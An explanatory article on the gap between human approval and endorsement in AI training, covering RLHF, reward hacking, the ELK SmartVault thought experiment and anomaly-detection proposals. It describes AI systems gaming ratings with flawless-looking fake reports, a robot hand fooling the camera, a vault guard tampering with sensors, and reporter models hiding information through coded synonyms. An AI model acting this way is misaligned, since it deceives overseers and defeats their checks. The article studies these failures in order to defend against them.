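# Human approval and human endorsement as training targets, and how a deceptive agent can exploit the difference

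## What approval and endorsement are, and how training uses ratings

Human approval and human endorsement are two judgments a person can make of the same work. Suppose a client pays a plumber to replace a corroded pipe behind a wall. The plumber opens the wall, leaves the old pipe in place, then closes and repaints the wall. The client sees fresh paint and a dry floor, and signs off on the job. The client has approved the repair but not endorsed it, because they would have refused to sign if they had known the old pipe was still there.

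The difference matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on ratings. People, or programs that stand in for people, judge what a system produces, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The *overseer* is the person, group or automated judge whose ratings steer training. *Approval* is the favourable judgment an overseer actually gives, with the information, time and state of mind they have when judging. *Endorsement* is the favourable judgment the same person would give knowing the relevant facts, with enough time to reflect, and with nobody manipulating them. (Where the overseer is a program, the endorsement that counts is that of the people it stands in for.)

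We can write approval and endorsement as one function with different inputs. Let $J(o, m)$ be the judgment a person reaches after observing $o$ in state of mind $m$. Approval is $J(o, m)$ for what the overseer actually observes and their state of mind at the time. Endorsement is $J(w, m^*)$, where $w$ is the full set of relevant facts and $m^*$ is the same person's mind after reflection and free of manipulation. A system can raise its approval by doing better work, which changes $w$ and usually $o$ too. It can also change $o$ alone, as the plumber did with the paint, or change $m$, but only better work reliably raises endorsement.

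Endorsement is a weaker standard than being right, because people can reflect for a long time on all the facts and still endorse something bad. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) contrasts approval with a "ground-truth" rating of how desirable an output is, which is a stricter standard than endorsement. Endorsement is also hypothetical, so nobody can observe it directly. Any experiment on the gap between approval and endorsement has to measure a substitute for endorsement, such as a known correct answer or a rating the same person gives later.

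### Four sources of the gap

The plumber profited from a hidden fact, and Casper and colleagues describe a similar case with a robot hand. People trained the hand to grasp an object while watching flat images of a three-dimensional scene. It learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching for it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that under certain conditions, feedback from such partial views is bound to produce systems that inflate their apparent performance, go to excessive lengths to make an impression, or both.

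An overseer can also see all the relevant information but lack the time or skill to use it. Raters who are paid per example have a reason to hurry, and Casper and colleagues consider the resulting mistakes fixable. They are less optimistic about hard tasks. In a 2022 study they cite, evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with no time limit. More time would not have turned those evaluators' approval into endorsement, because they didn't know the errors were there. A reader who is shown the false sentence will usually withdraw the good rating.

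People also mostly rate an output right after it is produced, before some of the relevant facts exist. Advice to buy a particular car may please the buyer that day but look foolish after a winter. Kanwal and Tran (2026) add in *Constructive Alignment* that people sometimes come to affirm a choice that felt like a sacrifice when they made it. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards some bad advice and fails to reward some good advice.

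The last source is a judge whom the agent has changed. The judge may have all the facts, and the problem is in $m$. Kanwal and Tran point to Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. They also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what the feed displayed shifted the emotions those users expressed. A system that interacts with its overseer for months has far more opportunity to influence them than a single sentence on a form does. This source also reveals a weakness in the definition of endorsement, which excludes manipulation but does not specify where it begins. Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems inevitably shape what people want and that such influence is not bad in itself. If so, someone has to decide what separates persuading an overseer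 from manipulating one, and reasonable people will disagree.

### How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to turn ratings into a training target. The system being trained has a *policy*, which is its rule for choosing actions or answers. The policy produces outputs, typically two answers to the same prompt, and the overseer says which is better. Casper and colleagues model this feedback as a function of the human, the example they are judging, and random noise.

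Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human ratings and supplies the reward. In the usual version, which goes by the name Bradley–Terry, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

A one-point lead in score means a predicted 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Fitting adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

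Finally, an optimiser changes the policy so that its answers score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy before this stage. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy's answers have drifted from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

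This procedure cannot take endorsement into account, because its only human input is the rating, which depends on what the overseer saw and thought at the time. If a real job and a fake one look identical to the overseer, they will get the same ratings on average, so the reward model has no basis in the data for scoring them differently, however large the model or the dataset. Changing the instructions does not help much either. A client who is asked "would you still sign if you knew everything?" will say yes, because the client believes the pipe is new.

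RLHF is still a reasonable method, because approval and endorsement agree on most ordinary outputs and people can often recognise good work that they could not produce or specify. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Casper and colleagues grant that rewards learned from people can be harder to exploit than rewards a programmer writes by hand. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now only one component of the later training of language models, alongside others such as training against answers that a program can check. Wang and colleagues argue that such checkers also leave a gap, because they reward a correct final answer whether the reasoning behind it was sound or invented. A test suite likewise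 checks only a narrow part of a model's work.

### Why optimisation widens a small gap

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward in a way its designers did not intend. It can grow out of a gap between approval and endorsement that looks negligible. Suppose an AI agent fixes software bugs, and an overseer scores each attempt from 0 to 10 after reading the agent's report. Of every 100 attempts, 60 are partial fixes with honest reports, which earn 5 for approval and would earn 5 for endorsement. Another 39 are thorough fixes, which score 8 on both. The remaining attempt fixes nothing but comes with a report that looks flawless, and it earns 9 for approval but would earn 0 for endorsement.

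Averaged over all attempts, approval is 6.21 and endorsement is 6.12, so an auditor comparing the two would see little to worry about. The developer could then sample several attempts at each fault and keep the one with the highest approval, a simple form of optimisation called best-of-n.

| Attempts sampled per fault | Average approval of the attempt kept | Average endorsement of the attempt kept |
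|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.21 | 6.12 |
| 6 | 7.92 | 7.39 |
| 100 | 8.63 | 2.93 |
| 500 | 8.99 | 0.05 |

Approval keeps rising as the number of attempts grows. With six attempts, selection mostly replaces partial fixes with thorough ones, which benefits everyone. With a hundred, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one attempt is a fake, and a fake is always selected if there is one.

Part of this is a general fact about choosing the best-looking option. A measured score is a true score plus an error, and the option on top tends to be one whose error points upward. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which credits the result to Smith and Winkler (2006) among others, gives the expected overstatement for the best of $K$ candidates, with fresh evaluation data, as

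$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores, $\kappa_K$ is how far the top candidate's score is above the average in units of that spread, and $h^2$ is the share of a measured lead that is real. As $K$ grows, $\kappa_K$ grows, and so do both the overstatement and the real gain, which is $h^2 \sigma \kappa_K$ in the same model. Errors of this kind make the winner worse than its score suggests, but no worse than a winner from a smaller pool. They can't explain the collapse in the table, which requires a kind of output that is rare, bad and overrated.

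The size of the average error is a poor guide to the danger, which depends on whether the errors affect the options the search is moving toward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a judge who overrates everything by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on the available data but predicts a large benefit from the option it ranks highest, whose real benefit is zero.

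The rise and fall also appears in experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied the effect of adding more ratings. They found that with $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable improvement by about 41 per cent.

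These experiments measure how much a reward model's scores differ from the ratings it imitates. They don't measure the gap between approval and endorsement, which is already present in the ratings. More comparisons slowly reduce the reward model's error, but they don't correct the raters' mistakes. If every rater scores a fake 9, a perfect reward model would also score it 9.

Wahi reports a failure of an automated judge in a working system. After an automatic revision of a prompt, the share of outputs whose rationale the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revision had added the judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at this did not change.

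### Two senses of deception

"Deceptive" is a natural word for the immaculate report, but it has two different meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard philosophical view, on which to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) doesn't require intent. It counts a signal as deceptive if it leads a receiver to a false belief and the receiver then acts on that belief in a way that benefits the sender.

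*Functional deception* is output that training selects because it creates false beliefs, while *intentional deception* requires an agent that aims to create them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test for this aim, due to Ward and colleagues, that considers only the agent's choices. Suppose the overseer were certain to believe the fault was fixed whatever the agent wrote. If the agent would then be just as willing to submit a blank page, it wrote the report to create the false belief. The test is simple in theory but hard to run on a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that distinguishing strategic deception from a reflex depends on what the model believes, and that models' beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals.

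Functional deception is enough to game approval. In the software example, no attempt was planned to fool anyone, but one in a hundred happened to look better than it was, and selection favoured it. Wahi makes the same point about optimisers in general, which don't need to represent the judge's weakness as long as they keep the outputs that score well. Aiming to deceive matters more once the overseer adds a new check. Outputs that were selected for getting past the old check have no advantage against the new one until training selects again, but an agent that aims to create a false belief can start looking for a way around it immediately.

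### Where the wording comes from

Neither word has a settled meaning in the literature. Kanwal and Tran define "reflective endorsement" as a person's support for a course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end of it. This definition accounts for hindsight but barely addresses hidden facts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses "action endorsement rate" for how often a chatbot affirms what its user did, so there the AI endorses the human. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses "approval" for the rating an overseer would give after considering an action at length, which includes part of what endorsement means here.

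The contrast between approval and endorsement comes from John Maxwell's reply to another of Christiano's projects, the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In that report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while a human judges it by video. They asked how to get the AI to report facts that it knows but the cameras do not show. Maxwell replied in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge Via Hypothetical Sensors*, a post of 30 December 2021 listed on LessWrong's topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. He thought the difficulty of the vault problem lay in telling human approval from human endorsement. In his example, an operator might approve what a deceptive guard does without endorsing it. He gave no other examples and did not define either term.

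## The SmartVault: a guard judged by its camera

The vault in Maxwell's example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and motorised defences that holds a single diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu give it an owner who can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the defences well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner builds an AI to operate them. The diamond stands in for things that matter more. Christiano and his colleagues worry about a powerful AI whose plans lead to footage of happy people, whatever has happened to the people themselves.

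### How the guard chooses a plan

The core of the AI is a *predictor*. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the forecast video and rate it. The developers collect these ratings and train another model to predict them. This is a reward model like the one in RLHF, except that it scores a forecast before the vault acts. A search procedure then goes through possible action sequences, and the vault carries out the one with the highest-scoring forecast.

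Write $c$ for the footage so far, $a$ for a sequence of actions and $P(c,a)$ for the forecast video. With the judgment function $J$ from the previous section, the search looks for

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; J(P(c,a),\, m),$$

where $m$ is the rater's state of mind. The owner would prefer a search that maximised $J(w(a), m^*)$, with $w(a)$ standing for everything that would really happen. The real state of the vault affects the first formula only through what the camera shows. Here are three plans the search might compare:

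| Plan | What happens | What the camera shows | Does the human approve? | Would the human endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the thief | The doors lock before the thief reaches the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Swap in a fake | The thief takes the diamond, and a glass copy replaces it too quickly for the camera to catch | The same | Yes | No |
| Tamper with the camera | The thief takes the diamond while the camera replays old footage | The same | Yes | No |

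All three forecasts look the same and so get the same rating. At best, the choice among them is down to luck.

It can easily be worse than luck, because the predictor assigns probabilities. Suppose the thief can beat the locks one time in twenty, and a video scores 1 if it ends with the diamond in view and 0 if it doesn't. Locking the doors then has an expected score of 0.95. Replaying old footage shows the diamond almost regardless of what the thief does, so it might score 0.999, and the search picks it. A more skilled thief would lower the score for locking the doors but not the score for tampering, so the reward favours tampering more as the real job gets harder.

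This is functional deception in the sense of the previous section, because the search only compares scores and involves no wish to deceive. The predictor also correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond.

Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the story with a simulated thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The human observer sees a safe diamond and gives a good rating, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape up photographs. Alexander stresses that the thief has not outwitted the AI. Making the guard more intelligent would not solve the problem, because a guard that could easily stop the thief would still let him through when cooperating earns more reward.

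### What the predictor knows

The owner could add more cameras, and the next section discusses that fix and several others. Christiano, Cotra and Xu instead start from the idea that the missing information may already be inside the AI.

Their argument concerns what it takes to forecast the video correctly. Suppose a plan replaces the live feed with old footage just before the theft, so that the picture no longer depends on the room. A predictor that did not account for the switch would wrongly predict an empty pedestal on camera. If a predictor correctly forecasts a diamond, some part of its computation must reflect the switch. They say that it "knows" the camera is unreliable, with quotation marks because they have no formal definition of knowledge. They rely instead on rough signs, such as a feature in the model's computation that reliably goes along with the fact and improves the model's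 predictions.

The argument is stronger for some facts than for others. A predictor could learn that a certain command always freezes the picture without keeping track of the diamond. Tracking the diamond helps it predict only if the diamond's location can affect something it has to predict. The paper includes a condition of this kind among its signs of knowledge. But knowing about the switch would be enough for the owner, who can reject a plan that disables the camera without finding out where the diamond went.

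Some evidence from real models suggests that knowledge can be present in a model without appearing in its output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites two results from 2022. In one, language models could often estimate whether their own answers were right. In the other, researchers recovered information about truth from a model's internal activity without directly supervising those internal states. Both used questions with known answers, which makes them easier than the vault case, where the people checking would not know the answer.

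To extract the predictor's knowledge, Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose giving it a second output, called a *reporter*. The reporter uses the predictor's inferences about what is happening, but it answers questions in words instead of producing video. When the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, an honest reporter answers yes for the locked doors and no for the fake and the tampered camera. The owner can then reject the two bad plans without understanding how either works.

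The rating procedure is the same, but the rater now observes more, which moves approval towards endorsement. Alexander explains why the reporter might be honest even if the guard is not. The developers train the reporter towards a separate target, so it gains nothing when a plan gets a high rating.

An honest reporter would not fully close the gap between approval and endorsement, because endorsement also requires that nobody has manipulated the judge. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the reporter is expected to handle only plain questions about things the human already understands. The paper gives the example of a person who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make more paperclips. Five years later the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them. Looking back, they can find nothing wrong with how they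 reached the decision, so no plain question would expose the marketer. The hope is to handle this case separately, by comparing the person with the versions of themselves who might have seen other advertisements, almost none of whom would care about paperclips.

### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

The reporter needs training too, and people have to supply the correct answers. They can't do this for sophisticated plans, because they would often be wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first proposes using easy cases. A much weaker AI runs the vault, and its plans are so simple that a person who sees the video and the actions can tell exactly what happened. Some of these plans include tampering, but only when it is clumsy and obvious. The developers train the reporter on these cases and hope that it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI takes over. The paper describes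 this as plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

To see how the plan could fail, they imagine that both the AI and the human think with a *Bayes net*, a network of facts in which each fact's probability depends on the facts with arrows leading to it. Whoever uses the network fixes the facts they have observed and works out how probable the others are. The predictor fixes the footage so far and the planned actions, works out what is probably going on, and from that forecasts the rest of the video. The human has a smaller and different network, and uses it to fix the whole video and the actions, work out what probably happened, and answer questions from the result.

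The intended reporter is the *direct translator*, which answers by converting what the AI's predictor represents as true into the human's terms. The AI's network might have an entry for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single entry for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and fills in the human's entry with the matching value.

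The *human simulator* answers with what a human judge would believe from the evidence the judge can see. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, ignoring everything else the predictor has inferred, and simulates how the human would reason about them. A predictor that has learned to forecast footage of people may already contain a good model of how people think, which a human simulator could reuse.

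Suppose the human believes that out of every 1,000 runs of the vault, 949 end with the diamond safe, 50 with an obvious theft and 1 with a theft that leaves no trace on the video. The human sees the diamond on its pedestal, which rules out the obvious thefts. That leaves 949 safe runs out of 950, so the human is 99.9 per cent sure that the diamond is there. The list of actions doesn't change their mind, because they can't follow it. The predictor can process the list, and it assigns a probability close to 1 to the camera replaying old footage while the thief walks out. The human simulator therefore reports with 99.9 per cent confidence that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

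"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also gives a version in which every term is exact, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The AI models each cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they infer objects from how these counts change, such as an object of size five that moves diagonally. When asked whether such an object is in a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probability of every history in which the right pattern of cells is there. The human simulator extracts the counts and reports how probable a human would find it. If something else produced the same counts, the two answers would differ, because the human simulator's answer is based on the counts rather than the cells.

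According to *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, the core difficulty is learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's. Christiano, Cotra and Xu credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with working on this problem long before them.

The reporter is trained on easy cases, where the human sees enough to get the right answer. In these cases the human's beliefs match what the AI knows, so the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and both get a perfect score. Adding more easy cases doesn't help, because the two agree on those as well. Which one the developers get therefore depends on which kinds of solution the training process happens to favour.

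Mistakes in the labels break the tie in the wrong direction, in favour of the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and in 20 of them overlook the same faint sign of tampering. The direct translator gives the true answer in those 20 cases, and training penalises it each time. The human simulator predicts the oversight, repeats it, and matches all 10,000 labels. It gains this advantage only when the mistakes follow a pattern, because neither model can predict random slips.

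Alexander makes the same point about a language model that learns from answers marked right or wrong. The developers want it to learn the rule "tell the truth". But if they believe even one false answer and mark it as right, that rule no longer fits all their marks, while the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

Researchers disagree about how much the mistakes matter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same failure earlier, was more concerned with the quality of the labels. They treat label quality as the second problem because the tie would remain even with perfect labels. They also expect a training method that favoured the direct translator to survive a few errors. For instance, if it could learn honest reporting from 10,000 examples, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. That order seems sensible,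 but it gives little reassurance to anyone whose labels come from hurried raters, whose mistakes are more frequent and fairly predictable.

If training does produce a human simulator, the reporter doesn't help the owner. It answers that the diamond is safe whenever the video would have convinced a person anyway, so the search favors tampering as much as before. The owner may even be worse off, because the reporter's answer looks like independent confirmation of the video.

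### The robot hand of 2017

Four years before the SmartVault report, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described the simulated robot hand from the previous section, which looked successful on camera by moving between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray wrote it up after joint work with DeepMind's safety team, and Christiano later co-wrote the SmartVault report.

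The project tested an early form of RLHF, in which a person compared pairs of short video clips. The system selected new pairs where it was least certain which clip was better. The method could work very well. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgments, which took the evaluator less than an hour, while the figure had about 70 hours of simulated practice.

In the hand example, the evaluator approved of a false grasp because they lacked only one fact, the distance between the hand and the object. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

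The hand is a real example of the first half of the thought experiment, in which optimisation finds behaviour that only looks right. Learning that behaviour required no concept of a camera or a viewer. The hand is weaker evidence for the second half, about hidden knowledge. The system had no predictor that forecast the video from an understanding of the scene, and its policy may never have represented whether the object was in its grip. If so, a reporter attached to the system would have had no hidden knowledge of the grip to report. The hand was also easier to fix than the vault would be, because its developers had discovered the trick and could see what the picture lacked, whereas the vault's owner can't follow the plans.

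### Is the scenario too simple?

A real AI is unlikely to reason with one tidy network of facts. A trained model will mix rules of thumb, correlations and methods that nobody has a name for, so a reader may well doubt that we can learn much about it from a problem with two neat networks.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept the description but reject the conclusion. They want a training method that works however the AI turns out to think, so one coherent case where a method fails is enough to rule it out. The vault meets their strict definition of failure, which requires that the model understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong.

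They also argue that a messy model will probably do something like network reasoning at least some of the time, among other things. They think it would be odd if a method produced honest reporters for messy models but not for this simple one. Messiness might at most delay the method's failure. In an example they call a caricature, a method that fails once a tidy network has a billion parameters might work for a messy AI until it has a trillion.

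They insist on the worst case because they worry about safety methods that work only as long as AI can't outsmart people. Such a method could look reliable for years and then fail soon after AI overtakes people in some important field, with little warning and no time to develop another. A method that works in the worst case wouldn't have this weakness. They can also test an idea against a simple case on paper in far less time than an experiment would take. They fear that systems that choose plans nobody understands would be so effective that somebody would build them even if others chose not to.

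These are good reasons to study the vault, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce a human simulator. An engineer choosing between two imperfect methods needs to know which is more likely to produce an honest reporter, and a method with a known counterexample might still work most of the time. The Alignment Research Center conceded in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its call for outside solutions, that such failures "may or may not come up in practice".

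## Proposals for exposing tampering in the SmartVault

An owner who distrusts the camera can try to see more of the room or get more information from the AI that made the forecast. Researchers have proposed many versions of both approaches. Christiano, Cotra and Xu test such ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a possible world, however unlikely, where that method would fail.

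### More sensors

The most obvious way to expose tampering is to install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and his colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. A capable enough AI might plan around every sensor, and they consider it unstable for an owner to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

Maxwell suggested keeping one sensor secret. The developers never ask the AI to predict the sensor's readings, but they show them to the people who label the videos, who may then notice tampering that the camera missed. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how this could fail if a human simulator learns to guess the secret readings too. The AI might notice the sensor or infer its likely location from the owner's habits. Even if it were unsure, it could predict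 what the sensor would show and simulate a human who sees that as well.

A more ambitious version trains the predictor to forecast any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor's position and type. The developers collect data by placing real sensors at random, then ask about sensors that nobody has installed. But every description in training matched a real sensor. If the predictor can detect that a sensor doesn't exist, it may infer that somebody typed something odd into the dataset, and its forecast could be almost anything. Also, if the sensor had existed, the AI might have found it and tampered with it, so the correct forecast could be the tampered reading.

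Maxwell used these imaginary sensors to look for a "pivotal" one, whose reading would reverse the human's verdict. Suppose a model predicts that a person who sees only the video $o$ will judge the diamond safe. A search then looks for an extra reading $s$ such that

$$J(o, m) = \text{safe} \quad\text{but}\quad J((o, s), m) = \text{stolen}.$$

The extra reading might come from a pressure plate in the floor, and show that a visitor left heavier by exactly the weight of the diamond. Maxwell presented this as a way of deriving endorsement from truthfulness. If the AI forecasts the readings truthfully, the search can find facts that would change the person's mind. Finding such facts suggests that the person approves of the plan without endorsing it. Maxwell also proposed predicting the person's verdict if they had longer to look, or more training in how the vault works. If the predicted verdict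 changes, the first one is suspect.

The search could also manipulate the judge. A sensor reading may change a person's mind for a bad reason, and a powerful search over exotic sensors could find one that works like propaganda. Maxwell's answer was to allow only basic sensors, such as cameras and microphones.

Experiments carried out after the event have a similar weakness. An AI that can fake a safe vault can probably fake a burgled one, so if an experiment it designed reveals a theft, that is weak evidence that one happened. The owner can't settle the matter by counting steps, because exposing real tampering can take more steps than faking the evidence. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which tampering that took $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to expose. Tampering that took 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose, but tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300, which is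 more than it would take to stage a simple fake in an untouched vault. An owner who relied on step counts would therefore find the most heavily tampered vault the least suspicious.

### Labels from the person who staged the theft

Another possible repair is to improve the labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a trusted person who runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer checks for three others, finds nothing, and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator knows the diamond is gone and labels the video accordingly, so training penalises a reporter that answers as the observer would.

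A better human simulator would avoid the penalty by working out what a tireless person would conclude after checking for all hundred flaws. It could then match every label a human operator could produce. It would still give the wrong answer if the AI used something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The operator's labels bring the reporter's answers closer to what the owner would endorse, but they can't correct errors that depend on facts no human knows.

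### Help from other AIs

AI assistants might extend that knowledge by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results, until a human operator understood enough to stage far more sophisticated thefts and label them correctly. The assistants might be untrustworthy. Methods such as debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, aim to prevent this. Christiano and his colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods succeed and that the assistants honestly explain everything they can.

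Even then, a model may acquire knowledge through training more easily than anyone can explain it. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in whatever way reduces its errors, whether or not a person could follow the change, but the assistants have to acquire knowledge in a form that people understand. Christiano and his colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might require much more computation to train. If so, the vault's AI could have learned ways to tamper that its owner's assistants had not yet discovered.

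This counterexample depends on a limit on how much computation the repair can use. Christiano and his colleagues want a repair that needs only slightly more computation than training the vault's AI without it. An owner willing to use a hundred times as much might avoid the problem. The limit seems reasonable if rivals are free to use the unrepaired system, which needs less computation.

Another proposal, imitative generalization, tries to bring people up to the predictor's level directly. It searches for the change to a person's picture of the world that would let that person make the best predictions. But the best picture may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to tell whether anyone had stolen anything.

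### Rewarding answers that vary

The remaining proposals keep the same labels but change what training rewards. The same video could come from a world where the diamond is in place or one where a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, while a direct translator's answers would differ. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

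The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains how a bad reporter could earn this reward by treating the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who watched the video could not tell whether the night watchman was awake. The reporter can answer "awake" or "asleep" based on an arbitrary digit in the predictor's state. Its answers then vary as the reward requires but carry no information about the watchman, and nobody can mark them wrong because no human knows the answer. When the owner asks about the diamond, the reporter can still answer according to what the video appears to show.

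Many people tried to repair this by rewarding only useful variation. A second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets more reward when the second AI succeeds. But the two AIs could then develop a code. The reporter might pass on information through its choice of synonyms or, if the developers forbid that, through made-up details about things the video leaves open, even the far side of the moon.

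Sam Marks proposed using continuity instead. In a series of thefts, the thief might put a false picture in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, but a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps between similar states. However, states that are similar inside the predictor may describe very different worlds. For example, if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning.

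All these ideas were entries in a contest that the Center held in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The prize-winning proposals got past every counterexample the organisers had already listed, and the organisers then described new ones for the main families of winners. The number and quality of the entries surprised them, and several contained ideas they hadn't seen. But most explored approaches they had already considered, and they admitted they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. In the original report, Christiano had put the chance that any worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 per cent.

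### Looking for the normal reason

Later in 2022 Christiano described a different approach, developed with Mark Xu, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It doesn't require the AI to answer questions. The developers start with cases where the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and look inside the predictor for the mechanism that makes it forecast this, called the "normal reason". When the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for a new plan, they check whether it does so for the same reason, and reject the plan if it doesn't.

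Suppose each frame normally looks like the last because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The explanation therefore no longer holds, even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. The owner doesn't have to know how the thief did it or where the AI stores its belief about the diamond.

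In the general version, a function $f$ measures some feature of the model's output, such as how strongly it forecasts a diamond. It varies around an average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on the trusted cases. For a new case $x^*$, the method asks how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on the trusted cases. An ordinary anomaly detector flags unusual inputs. This one should pass an unusual input that the model handles in the normal way, and flag an ordinary-looking one that it doesn't.

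A strict detector might raise the alarm over a harmless change, such as the owner replacing the camera with a different type, because the picture of the diamond would then also arise in a new way. A deeper difficulty is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of an explanation for what a neural network does. David Matolcsi, a former member of the Center, concedes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it is always a little fuzzy when an explanation is good enough. Christiano saw a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the Center now has the more basic goal of predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as one could by running it on many samples.

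### What tests have found

Even without a definition, experimenters test a detector by planting a known abnormal behaviour in a model and checking whether the detector finds it. They usually score the detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) turns the vault into computer code. A list contains a diamond, short pieces of code act as its protector and its robber, and three measurements check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In a faked case, the robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while altered code returns the right values for shine and the word. The detector had 5,000 easy examples without tampering and 20,000 harder ones, with no labels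 to show which of the harder ones were fakes. A tenth of them were fakes that passed all three checks.

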